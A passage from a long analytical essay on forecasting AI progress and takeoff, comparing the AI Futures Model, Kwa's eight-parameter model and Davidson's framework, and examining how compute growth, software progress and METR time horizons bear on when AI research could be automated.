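Here X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily compute and labour can substitute for each other. The forecasters' median estimate of ρ is about −0.15, which makes them slight complements, so a company needs both.

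If the weights are equal and a company gets 100 times as much coding labour with the same experiment compute, the formula takes the square root of the labour increase, which is 10, and the company gets through experiments about 2.9 times as fast. Even with unlimited labour, the formula would limit the speedup to a factor of nearly 90. The real limit depends on the weights, which nobody has measured.

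Research also depends on choosing the right experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. The growth of algorithmic efficiency, S, is

S′ = S^(1−β) × T × X

where T is taste and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After AI surpasses people at choosing experiments, better algorithms produce AI with better taste, which finds better algorithms. Suppose each doubling of efficiency brings m doublings of taste. With X held fixed, the yearly growth rate of efficiency is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress keeps accelerating if m is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

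With Eli Lifland's median settings, m is slightly too small for successive doublings of research speed to get faster, and each takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings do get faster. Compute also keeps growing during this period, so a company can reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, even if the doublings don't get faster.

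The forecast is later than the one in *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, partly because the group now models experiments separately. Under median settings, the predicted date for the Automated Coder's predecessor in that scenario, a slightly stronger milestone, moved about five years later. The forecasters attribute about two of those years to a smaller research speed-up from early AI, which the older model had overstated partly because of a bug. They attribute about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, new parameter estimates, and the need for experiment compute.

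### Revisions in 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and others thought the faster time-horizon trend was probably a temporary effect of scaling up RL. The forecasters set the doubling time at 5.5 months, between the old and new rates.

They reversed much of that discount about three months later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut it to 4.5. They cited METR's new task suite and the results of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

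By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had decided that the time horizon alone was too weak a basis for its forecast, so it added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and has the most weight in the combined forecast.

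A simplified version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 times, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20 times, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. He considered 1.04 a lower bound for current uplift, and starting there would take 44 months. The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That would be a doubling of uplift minus one every two months, but the surveys covered different groups of employees, and Kokotajlo gave some weight to colleagues who suspected slower growth.

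All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But the same people chose the settings for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured settings that fit their existing views.

The forecasters also began explicitly simulating the leading company's training run. In earlier versions, a better algorithm improved AI immediately, but a company first has to train a model with it. The change made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

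### Kwa's eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, who works on METR's time horizons, wanted something easier to understand and less sensitive to them. He pointed out that the setting for whether doublings get easier could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives his alternative, which has two equations:

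S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can automate. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of those tasks, and σ is the logistic curve. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour as it would without automation. That is twice as much at f = 0.5 and 100 times as much at f = 0.99.

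| Input | Kwa's range |
|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of research inputs, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Returns to all research inputs, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding new ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
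| Compute | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then gradually slower |

Most of these are educated guesses, and Kwa spent about 15 hours on the exercise. His median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its current level by 2035.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same date. On a logistic curve, the odds f/(1 − f) grow by a factor of e each time the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1/v. Going from one third automated to 99% multiplies the odds by 198, which takes 5.3 such steps. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of the range, effective compute has to rise by a factor of about 3.5 million. At 5 × 2.6 = 13 times a year, that takes just under six years, to late 2031. This calculation leaves out AI's help with research, which would bring the date forward, and slower compute growth and increasingly difficult research,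 which would push it back. In Kwa's simulations these effects roughly cancel.

The same shortcut gives early 2029 if 1/v is 1.5 and late 2034 if it is 4.2. In Kwa's sensitivity tests, 1/v and β also matter most. Labour's share matters less because human labour per remaining task and compute both grow quickly. But in this model, with mid-range values, increasing labour alone 100-fold raises research output only 2.6-fold.

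Several of Kwa's choices make his forecast later. In his model, AI never automates all research, progress accelerates only through its inputs, and research taste has no separate effect. But he let compute substitute for labour a little more easily than the AI Futures Project does, which makes the forecast earlier. He could not test the model on the past, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

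### Measured and assumed inputs

| | Davidson's framework | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly measured | Past hardware prices, research spending and algorithmic progress | Time horizons, recent compute, company revenue since mid-2026 | Recent growth of compute |
| Mostly assumed | Compute needed for full automation, the gap, investment after the 6% point, strength of bottlenecks | Horizon an Automated Coder needs, whether doublings get easier, research taste, future compute | Share of research automated now, 1/v, β, labour's share, growth after 2029 |
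| Meaning of compute | All training compute in the largest run | The leading company's whole stock, in fixed shares for training, experiments and AI coders | One series for the company's compute, used for both research and capability |
| Uses time horizons | No | Yes, with uplift and revenue since mid-2026 | No |

Some inputs treated as measured are only partly measured. Estimates of past efficiency gains depend on which benchmark a researcher uses, and figures for current uplift come largely from employees' own estimates.

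The three models define compute in ways that give different growth rates, and none equates it with pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute in notable training runs grew 4 to 5 times a year, compared with Kwa's 2.6 times for a company's compute. A company's largest run can grow faster than its total compute only while the run uses a growing share of the company's chips or of the year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth of the horizon directly to the growth of a company's total research and development compute.

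### Where a stall or a steady trend enters

In Davidson's framework, a pretraining stall would first appear as slower growth in spending on the largest training run. If training compute stayed flat for two years instead of growing fivefold a year, effective compute would be 25 times lower, a loss of 1.4 orders of magnitude out of a gap of four. But Davidson counts every improvement in training methods as algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who saw o3 score 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss could raise the algorithmic term to offset the lost compute. Some of that gain might instead belong to the tradeoff between training and inference compute. Steady growth in time horizons would not change any input directly, but it could persuade a forecaster that AI needs less effective compute to reach the 20% milestone.

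Kwa's model uses the same C in both equations. If a company's training runs stalled while it spent more on experiments, C would rise in the first equation and stay flat in the second, so the model would need two separate versions of C. Alternatively, one could leave C alone and change S, the factor of 5 per year. Kwa allows that progress could "hit a wall" if compute and staff stopped growing as fast and companies found nothing new to scale. But he notes that companies have already scaled pretraining, RL and inference, and that one or two more such inputs could keep progress going.

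The mid-2026 AI Futures Model ties the ECI to effective compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and better software adds the rest. That rule is hard to apply to 2025. GPT-5 came out a little over five months after GPT-4.5 and used less training compute by Epoch AI's estimate, yet it scored about 12 points higher, which is some ten months of progress at 15 points a year. Better software would have to account for the whole gain and also make up for the smaller run. The forecasters wrote that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". One of them added that the model's compute and staffing inputs dated from December 2025 and did not precisely account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", a backlog of gains that could push progress in 2026 above the trend.

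The time horizon enters the AI Futures Model in two places. A steady trend at the faster pace lowers the doubling time, as it did in April 2026. The trend also affects how much effective compute the forecasters think each doubling takes, and a pretraining stall would change that estimate too. Suppose horizons double every four months and an Automated Coder is 11 doublings away. If effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year, each doubling takes about 2.5 times as much of it, and the Automated Coder needs about 20,000 times today's amount. If training compute had stalled and effective compute had grown only 3-fold a year, each doubling would take 1.4 times as much, and the Automated Coder would need 56 times today's amount.

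A forecaster could avoid that drop by attributing the steady trend to faster algorithmic progress, which would restore effective compute growth to 15-fold a year and the requirement to 20,000. The time horizons of 2024 and 2025 fit both settings, because the model's estimate of effective compute comes partly from the trend the model is meant to explain.

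## What does the continuity imply for takeoff models?

Pretraining loss cannot be the main input to a takeoff model, because OpenAI's loss barely moved for almost three years while time horizons kept doubling. Total compute is harder to rule out because it kept growing, but since about 2023 horizons have grown roughly 75% faster relative to compute than they did before. Companies may have moved compute to better uses, in which case progress should slow when compute growth does. Or better software may have driven the trend, in which case progress could continue on slower compute growth and takeoff could be faster than compute-based models predict. Both explanations fit the past data and give similar dates as long as compute keeps growing at its current rate, but the dates can differ by years if that growth slows.

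### How many doublings compute buys

A simple test divides the growth rate of the horizon by the growth rate of compute:

elasticity = ln(yearly growth of the horizon) / ln(yearly growth of compute)

An elasticity of 1 means that the horizon doubles whenever compute doubles. At 0.5, the horizon doubles only when compute quadruples.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year. At the midpoint of 4.5, a horizon that doubles every seven months, and so grows 3.3 times a year, gives an elasticity of 1.19/1.50, or about 0.8. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows 8 times a year and the elasticity is 2.08/1.50, or about 1.4. The latest figure on Epoch AI's dashboard, from November 2026, is fivefold growth a year since 2020, which lowers the elasticities to 0.74 and 1.29.

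| Yearly growth of compute | Elasticity with seven-month doublings | Elasticity with four-month doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.74 | 1.29 |
| 4.5 times | 0.79 | 1.38 |
| 2.5 times | 1.30 | 2.27 |

If compute grew at the same rate in both periods, the elasticity rose by a factor of 7/4, whatever that rate was. Using the dashboard figure, a tenfold increase in compute used to come with a horizon about 5.5 times longer, and now comes with one about 20 times longer. Either each unit of compute began to contribute more, or another input grew. For compute alone to explain the faster trend at the old elasticity, it would have had to grow about 17-fold a year, and nothing in the public estimates suggests that.

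The fivefold figure is an average over six years, so it could hide a recent slowdown. On the same dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. These are worldwide sales, and the leading companies' compute has probably grown faster, so the last row of the table is an upper limit on the elasticity. But any slowdown in compute growth makes the recent speed-up harder to attribute to compute.

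The test's one serious weakness is that it compares two trends, so its estimate of compute's effect includes the effects of everything that rose alongside compute, such as better methods. It therefore does not measure what an extra chip would do.

### The same test with pretraining loss

The test does not work with pretraining loss as the input. Until February 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year while time horizons doubled about three times a year, or about 1.4 doublings for each 0.01 drop in loss. Loss then began falling by 0.156 a year. At the same ratio, horizons should have doubled 21 times a year, or once every 17 days. In its November 2026 update, METR found that they doubled every 3.6 months.

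Converting loss into effective compute does not produce one steady trend, though a forecaster could argue for doing so because small improvements in loss take a lot of compute. With the exponent from the 2020 scaling-law paper, OpenAI's loss implies that effective compute grew only about 1.6 times a year before February 2026 and about 45 times a year afterwards. The elasticity falls from more than 4 to about 0.6. That exponent comes from much smaller models, but no other exponent would give a steady trend either, because the input sped up sevenfold and the output did not speed up at all.

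On 5 December 2026, METR researchers published a possible explanation in an unfinished note that does not necessarily represent the whole organisation. As Techkoll reports it, neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index bends when OpenAI's loss does. The researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so gains in using tokens can raise a score while the loss stays flat. They suggest that OpenAI's models improved mostly at using tokens before 2026 and gained more from pretraining afterwards, and that the total happened to rise at a steady pace.

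OpenAI still forecasts capabilities from loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said in its announcement that further transformative capabilities should arrive at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Its best internal model had reached 0.732 by November 2026. At the 2026 rate of decline, the company would enter that range in two and a half months and reach its bottom in four. At the earlier rate, it would take between one and a half and two and a half years. The timing therefore depends almost entirely on which rate the forecaster expects to continue. The forecast also depends on OpenAI having guessed correctly what a given loss makes possible, which is hard to do in advance.

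### Why horizons might follow compute

Compute may still matter even though the trend continued, because better methods may themselves depend on compute. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker turn this idea into a formula in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, published in November 2025, before METR confirmed the faster trend on its new task suite.

The derivation starts with a function F that converts effective compute into a time horizon:

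Y = F(A × C)

Y is the horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. Write g for the yearly growth rate of a quantity, measured in logarithms, and γ for the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Then

g(Y) = γ × (g(C) + g(A))

This equation says that the horizon grows because companies use more compute and because they use it better. The next step concerns where better methods come from. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

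A′ = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A′ is the yearly increase in A, and E is the compute that a company spends on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If efficiency grows too quickly, the bottom of that fraction outruns the top and growth slows. If it grows too slowly, the reverse happens. Growth therefore settles at the rate that keeps the fraction constant:

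g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

At the pace at which compute has been growing, half of any gap from that rate closes within months. If a company keeps training and experiments as fixed shares of its total research compute, R, both grow at the same rate, and the two results combine into

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the ratio of those rates was also roughly constant. This means that F is a power law, and that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

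With the paper's values of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier is about 0.89, close to the elasticity of 0.8 for the seven-month trend and well below the 1.3 or 1.4 for the faster trend. To reach 1.3 with the same γ, experiments would need to be almost twice as productive at the margin as the paper assumes.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The comparison isolates compute because the models within each family were trained with the same methods. The log of the horizon rose almost linearly with the log of compute over about four orders of magnitude. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for models that had too little training data for their size. However, they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmark scores, and the line levelled off somewhat at the top.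 They do not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

### What a compute slowdown would do

They based their forecast on estimates of OpenAI's past compute and the company's own spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information. On those projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on that trend.

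More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the path to them falls after the slowdown. The 80% horizon is delayed more than the 50% horizon for the same reason, since it reaches any given length later. In a variant where extra compute brings diminishing returns, as results from the largest Llama and Qwen models hinted, even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

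Some of these dates already look too late. METR's November 2026 update put the best models' time horizon at about a work week, 14 months before seven-month doublings from GPT-5's first published horizon would have reached that length. The slowdown had not begun, so the error does not refute the idea that horizons follow compute. It does show that the forecast's 2019 to 2025 estimate of how much horizons grow with compute was out of date.

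A compute slowdown also matters less under the faster trend. Suppose compute growth falls from 5 to 2.5 times a year in January 2028 and horizons start from 40 hours in November 2026. Under the proportional formula, a four-month doubling time lengthens to seven months, and a seven-month doubling time lengthens to about twelve.

| Doubling time before 2028 | One-year horizon without a slowdown | One-year horizon with a slowdown |
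|---|---|---|
| 4 months | autumn 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 7 months | early 2030 | autumn 2031 |

The delay is about half a year on the faster trend and a year and a half on the slower one. On the faster trend, models cover most of the distance before compute growth falls.

The derivation assumes that experiments are the only input to better methods, so researchers, human or AI, never limit progress, and adding a million AI researchers would change nothing. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge this and offer their forecast only for a world without such a singularity, or for the time before one begins.

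Their appendix adds human researchers to the equation. With research staff growing 1.6 times a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, close to the 50% in the main formula. This extension still leaves out AI labour. In METR's original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues expected compute limits to slow horizon growth somewhat, partly offset by more investment in algorithms. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and METR now estimates that the best models have reached that range.

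### Inputs that rise together

When two inputs always grow at steady rates, their separate effects cannot be estimated from the data. Economists call this an identification problem. Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year, software efficiency threefold and the time horizon 3.3-fold. With suitable weights, a model can fit the past perfectly whether it attributes all, half or none of the time horizon's growth to compute. The predictions of these models differ only when the growth rate of one input changes.

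| Weight on compute | Weight on software | Doubling time so far | Doubling time if compute growth falls to 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | 7 months | 12 months |
| 0.44 | 0.44 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 0 | 1.08 | 7 months | 7 months |

The pretraining slowdown only partly shows which inputs drive capability gains. Growth in pretraining nearly stopped while other inputs kept growing, and no account that gives pretraining most of the credit fits OpenAI's models. But Epoch AI points out that RL, inference compute and written reasoning all grew within the same few months. Their individual effects are therefore hard to separate, as were those of the earlier inputs, which also rose together.

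OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times, so comparing them helps a little, but at Anthropic it is still hard to tell a late gain from RL apart from help from AI.

The Llama and Qwen comparison varies compute and holds methods fixed, as a clean test requires. Its estimate of γ, 0.454, is close to the weight on compute in the middle row of the table. But the models it covers differ in size, so it gives little evidence about extra compute spent on RL or longer reasoning. The whole disagreement about a slowdown depends on whether methods would have improved without extra compute for experiments, which the comparison doesn't test.

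Software progress is the hardest input to measure separately. Epoch AI's newsletter warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind the usual estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. The paper on compute slowdowns estimates software progress as the growth in the horizon trend that compute does not explain. Its result of about 3.5 times a year agrees well with Ho and colleagues' 2.8, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times. Because this estimate is derived from the horizon trend, it can't independently support a model of that trend.

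### The case that compute still led

A defender of compute-based models can argue that companies moved their compute rather than ran short of it. In 2024, OpenAI spent most of its research compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. RL and long chains of thought then used more compute, whereas pretraining had previously used most of it. On this view, forecasters who followed pretraining runs were tracking the wrong part of companies' compute, and the continued capability trend is consistent with a model that uses a company's total compute.

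Compute at the leading companies kept growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's yearly spending on compute had grown about 2.2-fold, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. Chip performance per dollar also improved about 1.5-fold a year, so the company's compute grew a little over threefold.

This defence explains why progress continued but has trouble explaining why it sped up. Threefold growth in compute is no faster than the historical rate, yet the doubling time of horizons fell from seven months to four. Defenders have to add that moving compute to RL brought a large gain, because the first units of compute in a new use help most. That is plausible, but it implies a limited gain, because once RL's share of compute stops rising, horizons should again follow total compute, from a higher starting point.

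The published formula handles such a shift poorly. An appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works out the error when training and experiments grow at different rates. Suppose experiments use 90% of research compute and grow 3.5x a year. The formula gives a doubling time of about seven and a half months if training runs grow just as fast, and about fifteen if their size stays flat. During 2025, when GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate, horizons doubled about every four months, faster than either figure. To fit this, the formula has to count a unit of compute as more productive in RL than in pretraining, and someone then has to estimate the exchange rate between the two.

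### The case that software led

Alternatively, better methods and more research may have sustained the trend. By the same formula, with γ at 0.454 and training compute growing fivefold a year, seven-month doublings require methods to improve 2.7-fold a year, almost exactly the rate that Ho and colleagues measured. Four-month doublings require about 20-fold a year, which is twice the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter but within its range of 2 to 50. If training compute had not grown, four-month doublings would have required nearly 100-fold a year. That is outside the range, so it is hard to attribute the whole trend to software.

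"Methods" in this sum covers everything except the size of the training run, including RL and the reasoning it makes possible. A new technique that takes little compute but has a large effect looks the same here as twenty ordinary years of improvements to pretraining recipes, so the 20 is not evidence that researchers had suddenly become more productive.

The evidence from 2026 is more direct. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. Mowshowitz quotes the remark in his discussion of OpenAI's loss figures. Ivanov's finding that about half of open models' progress came at a fixed loss supports the same view, although it doesn't show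 whether RL compute or better methods produced that half.

If this account is right, compute-based forecasts are too slow, because an input they treat as secondary is growing faster than they assume, and they put the risk of a fast takeoff in the wrong years. In a model driven by compute, most of that risk falls in the years when companies can still multiply their spending, and it is much lower afterwards. If software is the driver instead, the risk stays high for as long as AI keeps getting better at research, even if the largest data centres stop growing.

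The software account depends on a feedback that nobody has measured well. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They break the feedback loop into links and estimate the strength of each, though they describe their parameter estimates as very loose. The most uncertain link is how much a rise in AI capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. An acceleration could fizzle out because of a shortage of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments, or because the gains are confined to AI's skill at research, among other reasons. They do not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill had excluded that possibility by assumption eight months earlier.

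### A tenth of the compute

Cutting a company's compute in a takeoff model is a good way to see how much the model relies on compute. If a company suddenly had a tenth of its chips and cut its experiments, AI researchers and training runs in proportion, a takeoff model that defines effective compute as training compute times efficiency would handle the change badly. If the forecaster divides past training compute by ten, the company's best AI system becomes much weaker overnight, although the company still has it and can keep training it. If the forecaster leaves past compute alone, the takeoff model treats every new method as improving all the training the company has ever done, including runs that ended years ago.

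A better rule counts each operation at the efficiency of the methods in use when the company performs it:

Q′ = T × S

Q is effective compute, T is the number of training operations the company can perform in a year, and S is the efficiency of its methods. A tenfold cut in T immediately reduces the growth of Q tenfold. Growth then partly recovers, because S keeps rising and each new operation adds proportionally more to a stock that now grows slowly. If the number of chips stays fixed, Q eventually grows at the same rate as S.

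S also grows more slowly, because the company runs fewer experiments. Let r be the factor by which the cut reduces research output, and N the factor by which it slows progress overall. To reach the same effective compute with a tenth of the chips, the company needs methods 10/N times as efficient as it would otherwise have needed. Finding them is harder by a factor of (10/N)^β, so

N = r × (10/N)^β

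and therefore

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If ideas hardly get harder to find, β is near zero and progress slows only by a factor of r. If they get harder very quickly, better methods can't make up for lost chips, and N approaches 10. With r = 4 and β = 0.8, N is 6.

In simulations with the AI Futures Model, rewritten to use this rule, the cut also slows progress by a median factor of about 6 (80% interval 3.5 to 8), compared with a company whose compute and staff stay frozen at their existing level. The timing of the cut makes little difference. The factor is about 5 if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder and between 5.2 and 6 at later points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress and from how strongly that progress depends on experiments, which the forecasters estimated by asking AI researchers. The rule also treats training as one run that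 never ends, so a company that had to start a new model from nothing would lose more time.

A sixfold slowdown shows that compute can matter a great deal even when software drives progress, because software research depends on experiments and experiments need chips. This result depends on the AI Futures Model's assumption that labour and experiments are slight complements. A model in which AI researchers could do without experiments would give a much smaller slowdown.

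The rule also describes 2024 and 2025 better than the usual product does. OpenAI kept training on top of much the same pretrained model, and every RL run added operations at the latest efficiency. Under the rule, effective compute kept growing without a larger pretraining run, much as the scores kept rising.

### Why compute growth may slow

These disagreements matter in practice only if compute growth changes, and Epoch AI gave reasons in 2025 to expect that it will. Companies and investors are unlikely to spend a thousand times more at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They increase spending about tenfold at a time, see what the result earns, and then decide whether to expand again. Each step takes longer than the last, because it needs things that take longer to build.

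| What the company has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

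Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. Extrapolating that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with lengthening lead times. The argument applies to a company's whole stock of chips, so training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share.

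Epoch AI acknowledged several ways it could be wrong. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when such projects usually take one to two years. Better revenue forecasts could let investors commit earlier, and a government programme could pay in advance. Lead times might also grow only half as fast as Epoch AI guessed. Its November 2026 dashboard shows chip sales growing much more slowly than in 2023, but Epoch AI also writes there that the main trends look set to continue through 2030.

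The leading companies face two other limits. Epoch AI has found that Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their compute faster than the world's supply grows because they are taking a larger share of that supply. They could keep doing so for some years, because others still hold much of the world's AI compute. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production, and the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure.

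Training runs can't keep getting longer, either. Training time for leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, and its trend reaches that length around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). Without the gain from longer runs, fivefold annual growth in training compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. The outside estimates that gw uses put the largest runs at only three to four months, so the limit may be nearer the end of that interval.

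Under the proportional formula, if compute growth fell from 5 to 3.6 times a year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to five months. If it fell to 2.5 times, the doubling time would lengthen to seven months, returning horizon growth to its pre-2024 pace. A forecaster who later saw seven-month doublings might therefore conclude that the RL boost had ended, even if slower compute growth alone had caused them.

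### Changes a modeller could make

The effect of each change depends on how the forecaster set the amount of progress still needed for takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland's time-horizon method derives that amount from the trend. If horizons double every four months and an AI that can replace a company's coders is eleven doublings away, it arrives in 44 months, whether compute or software drove past progress. The distinction matters only once compute growth slows. If it falls to 2.5 times a year, the forecast stays at 44 months if software drove all the progress and lengthens to 77 if compute did.

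Davidson set his gap between 20% and full automation from comparisons with earlier models and brains, so the credit immediately changes the result in his framework. The table shows how long effective compute takes to grow by a factor of 10,000, his best guess for the gap, without any help from AI.

| Assumption about methods | Compute grows 5 times a year | Compute grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
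| Improve 3 times a year regardless of compute | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| Improve 20 times a year regardless of compute | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Improve in proportion to compute, with λ/β at 0.95 | 2.9 years | 5.2 years |

The row with twentyfold progress is based on the assumption that the whole speed-up of 2024 and 2025 was lasting software progress. If much of it was a one-time gain from RL, that row is far too fast, and the true figure is closer to those in the other rows.

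A modeller has at least five changes to choose from, and they can be combined.

Refitting a takeoff model to the trend since 2023 moves its forecast dates earlier, as happened when the AI Futures Project shortened its doubling time in 2026. It makes takeoff faster only in models like Davidson's, where the gap that takeoff must cross is not estimated from the same trend. The risk is that the refit extrapolates a gain that turns out to be temporary.

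Takeoff models should allocate compute separately to pretraining, RL, experiments and inference. This moves forecast dates earlier while a use with a small share of compute can still grow quickly, and later once it has reached its full share. It also slows takeoff somewhat, because AI researchers, experiments and training runs compete for the same chips. The model needs estimates of how much compute in one use can substitute for compute in another, and only the AI companies have good data on this.

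Takeoff models should count each training operation at the efficiency of the methods in use when it was run. New methods then no longer raise the value of past training, so gains reach models with a delay. Forecast dates move slightly later, and the fastest takeoffs, in which software doubles every few weeks on unchanged hardware, become less likely.

If compute growth slows before or around 2030, distant milestones are delayed most and near ones hardly at all. A takeoff that begins before the slowdown would be nearly as fast as without it. One that begins afterwards could take almost twice as long if methods depend on compute, but only slightly longer if they don't. Forecast dates can then split into an early group and a much later one, and a median that falls between them describes neither group.

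If a takeoff model lets AI labour improve the methods, its predicted dates move a little earlier, because AI does only part of the research until late. Takeoff can become much faster, since each improvement in AI then helps to find the next. How much faster depends on how well AI labour substitutes for experiments. The record to 2025 provides almost no evidence on that, because AI was doing so little research. Anthropic's 2026 data are the first that could help estimate it, but most of the useful data are confidential.
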